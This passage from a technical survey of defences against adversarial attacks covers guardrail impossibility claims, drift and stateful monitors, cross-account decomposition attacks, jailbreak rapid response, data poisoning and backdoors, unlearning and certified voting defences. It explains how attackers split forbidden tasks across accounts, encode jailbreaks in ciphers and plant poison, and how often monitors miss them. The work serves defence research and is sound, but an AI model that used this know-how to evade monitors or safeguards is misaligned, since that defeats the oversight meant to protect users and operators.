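3. Write a program that goes through all unacceptable prompts and all possible proofs. It stops when the checker accepts a proof of the statement for some prompt x, and then outputs x.
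4. This program hardly gets longer as n grows, because only the digits of n change. For a large enough n, it is shorter than n.
5. If the search ever succeeded, a program shorter than n would output x, which contradicts the statement that the checker had just verified. The checker therefore never accepts a proof of any of these statements, although infinitely many of them are true.

The argument closely follows a version of Gödel's theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but this doesn't follow, because a filter can block a prompt however long the programs that output it are.

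A policy might forbid every prompt containing the word "bomb". A filter that searches for the word blocks all of these prompts, even though there are infinitely many and, for most of them, no checker can prove the length of the shortest program that outputs the prompt. People could still ask about explosives without using the word, but the theorem doesn't cover that problem, which arises because the policy doesn't forbid everything its owner wanted to forbid.

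The third step also assumes a program that can go through all the unacceptable prompts and no others. Anyone with such a program could use it to build a perfect filter. If nobody can write one, which seems likely for a policy against harmful requests in general, the proof as written doesn't apply.

A second theorem covers real systems, which accept prompts only up to some maximum length. In one of its two cases, some short program can output each unacceptable prompt, so the statement about program length is false for all of them. Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied because the checker doesn't verify that statement. But the theorem guarantees a true statement that the checker can't verify, and a checker should reject false ones. The maximum length also makes the number of prompts finite, so a table listing every unacceptable prompt would be a perfect filter. Such a table is possible in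 principle, but nobody could build it because a prompt can be as long as a shelf of books.

The proof doesn't use distributions, so it adds no evidence about the overlap between clean and malicious data. If it did show that all guardrails fail, that would include monitoring, since Vassilev counts drift detection, anomaly detection and audit trails as guardrails.

### What NIST recommends

NIST's "continuous-monitor-and-update" model of security combines constant searching for attacks, regular updates and quick recovery. Vassilev says the aim is to make finding a new attack cost more than attackers can afford.

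Experiments support this advice better than the theorem does. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues broke most of the defences they tested, and Vassilev cites a large public competition in which prompt attacks on AI agents nearly always succeeded. When filters fail this often, defenders need a plan for what to do after an attack succeeds.

Whether updates can make attacks impractical depends on how common successful prompts are. Goodfellow's rough estimate is that an attacker needs 1/r attempts to find a new attack, where r is the fraction of attempts that succeed. After a known attack is blocked, the attacker needs about 50 more attempts if one in 50 works, and about a million if one in a million works. An update that blocks only the exact prompts already found leaves r almost unchanged, so it has to block similar prompts as well.

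### What a monitor can measure

Operators can watch for drift, a change over time in the inputs a system receives or in how well it handles them. The simplest sign is a fall in accuracy, but measuring accuracy requires correct answers for recent inputs, and these often arrive late or never. Another method is to train several models on different subsets of the features and track how often they disagree. Sethi and colleagues report that Smutz and Stavrou used this method on malicious PDF files and treated a sudden rise in disagreement as a sign of attack.

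Most drift detectors treat every change alike, whether it comes from an attacker, a new group of customers or a holiday. They can also miss rare attacks. Suppose a service receives a million inputs a day, and 1% of clean inputs have a feature that every attack also has. The daily count of that feature is then about 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 100. A hundred attacks a day raise the count by one standard deviation, which is hard to distinguish from normal daily variation. Over 30 days, the excess grows to more than five standard deviations of the 30-day count, but a rise in the clean rate from 1% to 1.01% would produce the same excess.

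*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies should expect attacks on applications built on language models and keep the records needed to investigate them. It lists signals for 14 kinds of threat. Some can be seen in a single item, such as invisible characters in a prompt, or instructions in the output of a tool that should return only data. Others appear only over time. A user may keep rephrasing a request after refusals, someone may manipulate the feedback that a system learns from, or one document may start to dominate the search results of unrelated users.

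An attacker can evade the single-item signals, as they can any other detector of single inputs. Signals that develop over time are harder to evade when the attack depends on the behaviour that produces them. For example, a document planted to influence many users has to appear in many users' results.

### Related queries from one user

Attackers who cannot see an image classifier's internals often build an adversarial example by sending it many slightly different versions of one picture. A stateful detector, which takes earlier inputs into account, can look for this pattern. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) describes a detector that stores each user's recent queries and converts every picture into a list of numbers, so that similar pictures get similar lists. The detector flags a new picture if it is too close on average to its nearest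 neighbours in the user's history. The paper sets the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the training images if they arrived in random order.

Real users don't always send pictures in random order. Successive stills from a security camera, for example, are nearly identical, and *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) warns that similarity checks may flag them as an attack. The 0.1% figure may therefore be much too low for some customers.

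Keeping a separate history for each user also gives attackers a reason to open more accounts. The detector clears its stored queries after each detection, so it flags only a small share of the queries in an attack. According to *Blacklight* (2020), this leaves it vulnerable to a persistent attacker with several accounts. The Blacklight defence also looks for similar queries. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) reports that the defence reduced the success of some leading attacks to as little as 0%, but later attacks got past it.

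A method called boundary detection counts how many of an account's queries make the classifier give two answers nearly equal scores, because attackers often work close to the point where the answer changes. It doesn't compare pictures with one another, and camera stills would usually pass unless they showed something ambiguous to the classifier.

None of these methods detects an attacker who prepares the picture on another model and sends it only once, because there is no series of similar queries to find. Kaya and colleagues found that such attacks fail more often.

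### Attacks spread across accounts

An attacker can split a forbidden task into parts that each look harmless to a language model. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that attackers had used this method with its coding tool against about thirty organisations, and that it had identified the campaign by combining evidence from separate sessions.

*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) tested a monitor that examines a user's separate conversations together. The monitor reduced misuse, but attacks that split the task into parts could still often evade it.

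*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that links activity across accounts. An ordinary monitor first gives each request a suspicion score. The system then groups the request with earlier ones on similar subjects, regardless of who sent them, and keeps the most suspicious examples in each group. If a request scores highly, or a group accumulates enough moderately suspicious ones, a language model examines the collected evidence and decides whether to refuse the request. About 99% of traffic skips this last step and is hardly delayed.

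Brown and colleagues hid simulated cyberattacks in ordinary coding and web-browsing conversations. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests. Their false positive rate was the share of harmless conversations in which the monitor refused a request.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
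| 10 | Linking accounts | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
| 10 | Ordinary | 75% | 2.7% |
| 100 | Linking accounts | 66% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Linking accounts | 85% | 4.3% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 85% | 9.0% |

The new monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier. But at the setting that catches 85% of attacks, it would refuse something in about 1,170 of 27,200 harmless conversations. If 272 harmful conversations were mixed in with these, at most about one flagged conversation in five would be malicious. On a real service, attacks are probably much rarer than one conversation in a hundred, so an even smaller share of flagged conversations would be malicious.

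Six testers then spent two months attacking the monitor with full knowledge of how it worked. They found that the monitor could split one attack across different groups, and that ambiguous examples stayed in memory too long and caused false alarms. Brown and colleagues changed the design to reduce both problems. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers tended to reuse variants of a prompt even when they switched accounts. It caught 82% of the 644 sessions in which testers tried to deceive it, for instance with fake approvals. Brown and colleagues say their monitor doesn't solve the problem, since an attacker who works hard at disguise can still complete part of a task.

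### Identical records, different outcomes

Suppose three accounts each ask a chatbot to write one part of a program. The accounts may belong to three strangers with unrelated projects, or to one person who combines the parts elsewhere into something harmful. The service has the same records in both cases, so its monitor must treat them the same way. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao et al., 2026) proves that no analysis of the requests can distinguish the two cases, even if the monitor knows exactly what each request is for. Suspicion scores, groupings and draft answers all derive from the same requests, so they add no evidence about who combines the answers.

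Sun and colleagues also calculate what a monitor can achieve without that evidence. A harmful task needs several parts, and honest users request each part too. If the monitor can't tell which request for a part is the attacker's, it can stop the attack for certain only by refusing every request for one of the parts. The cheapest choice is the part that the fewest honest users want. Let D be the number of honest requests for that part, added up over all the harmful tasks. If the service is willing to refuse B honest requests on average, and the attacker tries only once for each part, the attacker's success rate on the least protected task is at least

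1 − B/D

Sun and colleagues assembled 91 tasks and 11,393 honest requests for parts of those tasks. To stop every attack, the monitor would have to refuse 17.5% of the honest requests (D = 1,998). If it could refuse only 1%, or about 114, attacks would still succeed about 94% of the time.

If the honest requests for each part come from accounts the service already knows, and attackers always use new ones, the monitor can refuse requests from new accounts. Doing so would stop every attack in the same data while refusing 0.8% of the honest requests. But if attackers can retry after a refusal and the monitor may refuse at most 1% of honest requests, their success rate rises to 37% with two attempts and 92% with sixteen.

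In experiments, Sun and colleagues allowed a monitor to refuse at most 1% of the honest requests for the same parts and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. The best practical monitor within both limits let through 97.6% of attacks. Their version of the design by Brown and colleagues stopped no attacks. Their version of *TwinGate* (2026), a monitor for services that can't identify their users and have only the text of past requests, also stopped none.

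These results are compatible with the successes that Brown and colleagues reported, whose monitor interrupted more harmless conversations. The harmless traffic in their tests was also general coding and web browsing, while Sun and colleagues chose honest requests for the same things the attackers wanted. How well such a monitor works on a real service depends on how many honest users make those requests and how many of them have accounts with a history.

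### Attackers who wait, spread out or need only one success

Monitoring is a form of detection, so the limit TPR ≤ FPR + TV applies to it, with TV measured between honest and malicious histories. In the example of the three accounts, the histories are identical, so TV is zero. A monitor does better than a detector of single inputs only if the attacker's history differs from an honest one.

Patient attackers can make that difference small. In the earlier example with d = 1, averaging the scores of nine malicious inputs from one account worked as well as scoring a single input at d = 3. If the attacker sends nine honest requests for every malicious one, the monitor needs 900 requests to do as well, so a monitor that stores only the last 100 never can. If the attacker sends one request from each of many accounts, averaging by account doesn't help, because each account has only one score.

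Goodfellow suggests slowing repeated attacks by limiting how many queries each user may send, since honest users often need only a few. With a limit of ten a day, an attack that works once in 50 attempts takes five days, or one day with five accounts. An attack that works once in a million attempts takes about 270 years, or a year with 270 accounts. Such limits help mostly when the model seldom fails, and only if new accounts are hard to get. To make accounts harder to get, Sun and colleagues suggest payment, reputation and reliable identity checks, but these exclude some honest users and reduce privacy.

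A monitor that learns from repeated attempts also can't help if the first success does all the harm. Goodfellow's example is a forged political image that needs to pass a fake-image detector only once before it spreads. The detector's approval may even make the forgery more believable. A language model's answer is equally hard to take back. In the tests by Brown and colleagues, an attack counted as caught might have obtained several useful answers before the first refusal.

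Monitoring is better suited to harm that accumulates gradually or that the defender can reverse. A spammer has to send many messages to make money, so blocking the campaign after the first thousand prevents most of the damage. A bank can hold a suspicious payment for a day while someone checks it. When the harm is neither gradual nor reversible, a defender may have to restrict what the system can do. An assistant without permission to send money can't lose it to a prompt injection, even if nobody notices the attack.

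## Retraining quickly, and training that tolerates poison

After noticing an attack, the defender still has to change the system so that the same method doesn't work again. NIST's advice depends on doing this quickly.

### The response cycle

A typical response has five steps:

1. Notice that an attack has succeeded, through monitoring or a user's report.
2. Collect examples of the attack and generate variants, so that the update covers more than the exact inputs already seen.
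3. Retrain the filter or the model on these examples together with clean data.
4. Test the new version on old and new attacks, and check how many clean inputs it flags.
5. Deploy it and go back to watching.

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this cycle on jailbreaks. They used three language models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. In front of each they put a filter, which was a second language model that checked every prompt. They then attacked with six methods, which included writing the harmful request in a cipher and leading the conversation towards a forbidden topic over several turns.

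The defender saw as few as one successful example of each of six attack methods. Another language model wrote up to 1,000 variants per method, which imitated the example's style but asked for other harmful things. Peng and colleagues trained the filter on these variants and on harmless prompts. New attacks by the same six methods then succeeded 99.6% less often on average. Attacks by modified methods, such as Morse code in place of a simpler cipher, succeeded 93.6% less often.

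About 12% of attacks succeeded when the filter learned only from the observed examples, compared with 1.3% when it also learned from 1,000 variants per method. A defence that used less compute, in which a language model wrote text patterns to block, also worked well against the original methods but did worse against the modified ones.

For the fourth step, Peng and colleagues set the filter's threshold to keep refusals of harmless prompts near their old level, and these refusals rose only slightly. But the harmless test prompts came from the same collection as the harmless training prompts. Peng and colleagues think the filter did well partly because it had adapted to that collection, so other users might see more refusals.

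The modified attacks were also not adaptive, because the researchers chose them without looking at the updated filter. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know how the response works may be able to design attacks that evade it.

### What speed is worth

Suppose an attack succeeds 100 times a day, and the defender takes three days to notice it and two more to repair the system. The attack succeeds 500 times in total. Cutting the repair to half a day reduces that to 350, and even an instant repair would leave the 300 successes that came before the defender noticed. Noticing the attack in one day instead of three would prevent 200 successes, compared with 150 for the half-day repair.

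Speed matters more if the attack spreads. If 100 attacks succeed on the first day and the number doubles daily, the total is 3,100 when the repair takes five days and 1,500 when it takes four, because more attacks succeed on the last day than on all the earlier days combined.

Attackers also keep looking for new methods. Suppose each method succeeds 100 times a day, and attackers need ten days after each repair to find another. If the response takes five days, the system is open for five of every 15 days, and attacks succeed an average of 33 times a day. A response of three and a half days lowers the average to 26. But if attackers need only one day to find a new method, the averages are 83 and 78, so the faster response hardly helps. In that case, the update has to make new methods harder to find, which is why the variants in the second step matter.

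A defender can sometimes discover an attack method before anyone does harm with it. Peng and colleagues recommend bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report weaknesses. They also point out that people may try a jailbreak on something minor, such as getting the model to swear, before they use it for something dangerous. A defender who monitors minor violations can therefore get an early warning.

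None of this reverses damage already done. If one successful attack in 1,000 causes permanent harm, 500 successful attacks cause 0.5 such cases on average, and 350 cause 0.35. Peng and colleagues write that rapid response may not be enough on its own when a single harmful output can do substantial damage.

### Retraining on bad data

A defender who discovers a backdoor may have identified only some of the poisoned records, since the rest can look just like clean ones. Schoepf and Foster (2024) note in *Potion* that retraining from scratch then fails, because the remaining poison teaches the new model the same trigger. With a language model, about 250 leftover documents could be enough to restore the backdoor after an expensive retraining run.

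New data can be poisoned too, because in the response cycle the filter learns from examples that attackers wrote. Attackers could fill their harmful prompts with medical terms, for instance, so that the updated filter starts refusing ordinary questions from doctors. The 2008 attack on a spam filter worked the same way.

Retraining also has to include unfamiliar data to keep up with change. A malware classifier, for example, must learn new families of malware as they appear. Samples from a new family may look unlike the old training data, but so may samples containing an attacker's trigger. The classifier can't learn the new family if the defender discards everything unfamiliar. Accepting everything lets in the backdoor, which testing the new version on clean data probably won't reveal.

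Even updates with good data can raise the false positive rate. If each update added a tenth of a percentage point, few people would notice a single one, but after 20 updates, a service with a million clean inputs a day would wrongly flag 20,000 more of them every day.

### Unlearning poison that someone has found

Retraining a large model from scratch is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to repair the existing one. Machine unlearning adjusts a trained model with the aim of making it behave as if it had never been trained on certain examples.

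Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight unlearning methods under favourable conditions, giving each the complete list of poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computing power used in the original training. No method removed the effects of every attack as well as retraining without the poison did.

One of the attacks aimed to lower an image classifier's overall accuracy. With 1,250 poisoned images among the 50,000 in CIFAR-10, accuracy fell to 69.6%. Continuing to train on the clean images raised it to 86.7%, close to the 89.2% from full retraining. But this method typically failed against attacks that targeted particular images. Another method, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse on the poisoned examples. It helped against targeted attacks on the image classifier but not against those on the language model GPT-2.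 After the attack on overall accuracy, it left the classifier no better than chance.

Pawelczyk and colleagues also looked for traces that do no obvious harm. They added recorded random noise to some training images and, after unlearning, checked whether the model's gradients still correlated with it. Every method left traces of the noise, although most had done well on a standard unlearning test, which involves guessing whether an example was in the training data.

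They suggest two reasons for these failures. Poisoned examples change the model's parameters much more than randomly chosen clean ones, so undoing the change takes more computation. The poison also pushes the parameters in directions that clean examples barely affect, so further training on clean data doesn't push them back. Experiments with simple linear models supported both explanations.

*MUBox* (2025) also reports that how well unlearning works can vary significantly with the type and setting of the attack, even when the defender has identified the poison. One method preserved a classifier's accuracy when it had to forget 2,500 images but not when it had to forget 5,000.

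*Corrective Machine Unlearning* addresses the harder problem of repairing a model when the defender has found only a small part of the bad data. Schoepf and Foster developed a method for this problem that reduced accuracy by 1.41% on average, compared with 5.68% for an earlier method. That is a large improvement, but if each of ten successive repairs reduced accuracy by that much, the model would lose more than a tenth of its accuracy.

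Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, report more encouraging results for models that summarise documents. They poisoned the fine-tuning data so that the models reversed a document's sentiment, added toxic language, changed facts or misrepresented social groups. Their defence estimates how strongly each training example influenced the model, selects the most influential fifth and checks those for the four kinds of fault. It then applies gradient ascent to the examples it flags.

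With 10% of the data poisoned, the defence removed 85.3% of the bad behaviour on average and hardly changed the quality of the summaries. Retraining without the flagged examples removed all of it. Both methods began with a 14-minute search for the poison, after which the repair took another 14 minutes and retraining took 18. For larger models, a repair took about eight minutes and retraining took several hours.

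Thota and Nilizadeh also tried an attack that spread the poison evenly over examples with high, medium and low influence. The defence found 73.8% of this poison, down from 90.4%. The paper gives two different ranges for the behaviour restored after adaptive attacks, 78–82% and 89–91%, so it is unclear how much such attacks reduce recovery.

These attacks changed how the model summarised ordinary documents, so the changes were visible when Thota and Nilizadeh measured influence on 1,000 clean documents. A backdoor with a rare trigger barely changes the summaries of clean documents, so its training examples might not rank among the most influential. The defence also checked for exactly the four faults the researchers had planted.

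### Voting among models trained on separate data

All these repairs need a list of bad records, but the training method that Levine and Feizi (2020) describe in *Deep Partition Aggregation* does not. A fixed rule assigns each training record to one of k groups, based only on that record's content. The defender trains a separate classifier on each group. All k classifiers vote on each input, and the class with the most votes is the prediction.

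Adding or removing one record changes only one group, so it can change at most one vote. Suppose there are 50 classifiers, of which 33 vote "dog", 12 vote "cat" and 5 vote for other classes. An attacker who changes ten votes from "dog" to "cat" makes the result 23 to 22, and "dog" still wins. The number of changes that an answer is certain to survive, apart from a small correction for ties, is

(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2, rounded down

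The proof holds for any poisoned records, including ones with exactly the same distribution as clean records, and it holds even if the attacker knows the whole procedure. In the example, the answer is guaranteed to match the one clean data would have produced, as long as the attacker added or removed at most ten records. The defender still has to decide whether ten is a realistic limit, and the answer from clean data might be wrong.

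The guarantee also covers backdoors, but *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds the condition that the trigger must not work on classifiers trained on clean data, because voting doesn't protect against ordinary adversarial examples.

Levine and Feizi measured how many changes the method tolerates while still classifying half of the test images correctly with a guarantee.

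| Images | Classifiers | Accuracy without an attack | Changes tolerated for half of the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST (digits) | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |

With k classifiers, no answer can be guaranteed against more than k/2 changes to the training data, so a defender would like many classifiers, but each one then learns from fewer examples. With 250 classifiers on CIFAR-10, each trains on about 200 images, and both the accuracy and the guarantee get worse.

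Nine changes are very few among 50,000 photographs. The patch attack that Esfandiari and colleagues tested worked 98% of the time with five poisoned photographs. Levine and Feizi count an altered photograph as two changes, a removal and an addition, so this attack makes ten. That is one more than the vote is guaranteed to survive for half of the test images, though the vote might survive the attack anyway.

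Later versions of the method do somewhat better. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) divides the data more finely and uses each record in several classifiers. *Run-Off Election* (2023) adds a second round of voting, where each classifier chooses between the two leading classes. This raised the share of images that the ensemble is guaranteed to classify correctly by up to 4.8 percentage points on MNIST and 4.7 on CIFAR-10.

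Wang and colleagues conjecture that no defence can tolerate more than roughly N/n poisoned records, where N is the size of the dataset and n is the number of clean records needed to learn the task. A defender who trains each classifier on about n records gets N/n classifiers, and their vote can withstand up to half that many poisoned records. If the conjecture is right, voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that the classifiers learn from as little data as possible.

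To guarantee an answer against 250 added documents, a defender would need at least 500 language models, each trained on a five-hundredth of the data, and nearly all of them would have to agree.

The guarantees are much larger if the attacker can change only labels, because every classifier can then learn from all the images without their labels. With 1,000 classifiers on CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi guaranteed correct answers for half of the test images even if an attacker changed 392 labels. Accuracy without an attack was 89.0%.

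Their calculation assumes the worst case, in which a single wrong label changes a classifier's vote. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, instead calculated how many wrong labels each classifier can withstand. For one type of classifier on CIFAR-10, the median guarantee was 219 changed labels with ten groups and 173 with 1,000. Levine and Feizi reached a higher figure, 392, with other classifiers, so the main benefit is that the defender can train ten models instead of 1,000. In other tests by Mohgaonkar and colleagues, one model trained on all the data had stronger guarantees than the vote. Their main results are exact only for infinitely wide networks and approximate for real ones.

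Defenders can also limit each record's influence by adding random noise during training, a technique from privacy research. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) uses it to obtain guarantees against backdoor attacks, in which the attacker alters both the training data and the input.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

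Someone who buys a finished model had no say in how it was trained. In the earlier example, a bank bought a loan model from a firm that had planted an undetectable backdoor. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* describes how such a buyer can sometimes remove a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. The paper compares this to handwashing, which removes invisible germs and does no harm if there are none.

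The idea comes from a method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds whole numbers that wrap around at some limit, like the hours on a clock, and gives wrong answers for a randomly scattered 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u and has the program calculate x + u and y − u, then add the two results, which cancels out u. All three calculations are right at least 55% of the time, so if the user repeats this with new random numbers, the most common answer is almost certainly correct, even if the user doesn't know which inputs cause errors.

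Now suppose the bank's model produces a credit score, and the true score is close to a linear function of the n numbers in an application. The bank generates two random applications that lie on a straight line with the real one, gets the model's scores for both, and extends the line to work out the real applicant's score. It does this several times and takes the median. Each random application, taken alone, is an ordinary random input, and the model is right about nearly all of those. An applicant who has paid for a secret alteration gains almost nothing, because the altered application never reaches the model.

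Averaging the model's scores over slightly changed versions of the real application would be less safe, because the firm could have corrupted the model's answers for that application and everything close to it without noticeably lowering overall accuracy.

Extending the line magnifies errors. For the final score to be within some margin of the true one, the theorem requires the model's scores to be within that margin divided by 20n on nearly all ordinary inputs. If an application contains 100 numbers (n = 100) and the bank can accept an error of 20 points, the model's errors on those inputs must be below a hundredth of a point. The bank needs no labelled examples for this calculation, while training a new linear model would take at least on the order of n of them. If the noise in the true scores is harmless, a refined version magnifies errors somewhat less and prevents the firm from pushing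 the average score for any application up or down.

The paper also shows how to replace a whole model when the inputs are yes-or-no features and the true answer depends mainly on a limited number of patterns in them, as in a small decision tree. The buyer queries the suspect model to find which patterns matter, then estimates their weights from trusted data. The new model's distribution has almost the same shape whether or not the original had a backdoor. The small total variation distance helps the defender here because the supplier's choices have almost no effect on the result.

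These methods require the original model to be accurate on average, which the buyer can check with labelled examples. Measuring the error rate to within one percentage point takes on the order of 10,000 examples. The methods also require the true answers to follow a rule of a known, simple kind. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* treats this second requirement as a security assumption because the buyer can't always check it. The paper also proves that no such method works for every distribution of data.

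The main theorems also assume that inputs are spread evenly over a known set. Photographs aren't spread this way, and nobody knows a simple formula for whether a picture shows a cat, so the theorems don't cover ordinary image classifiers or language models. The paper describes its results as preliminary evidence that similar techniques could eventually work on real models.
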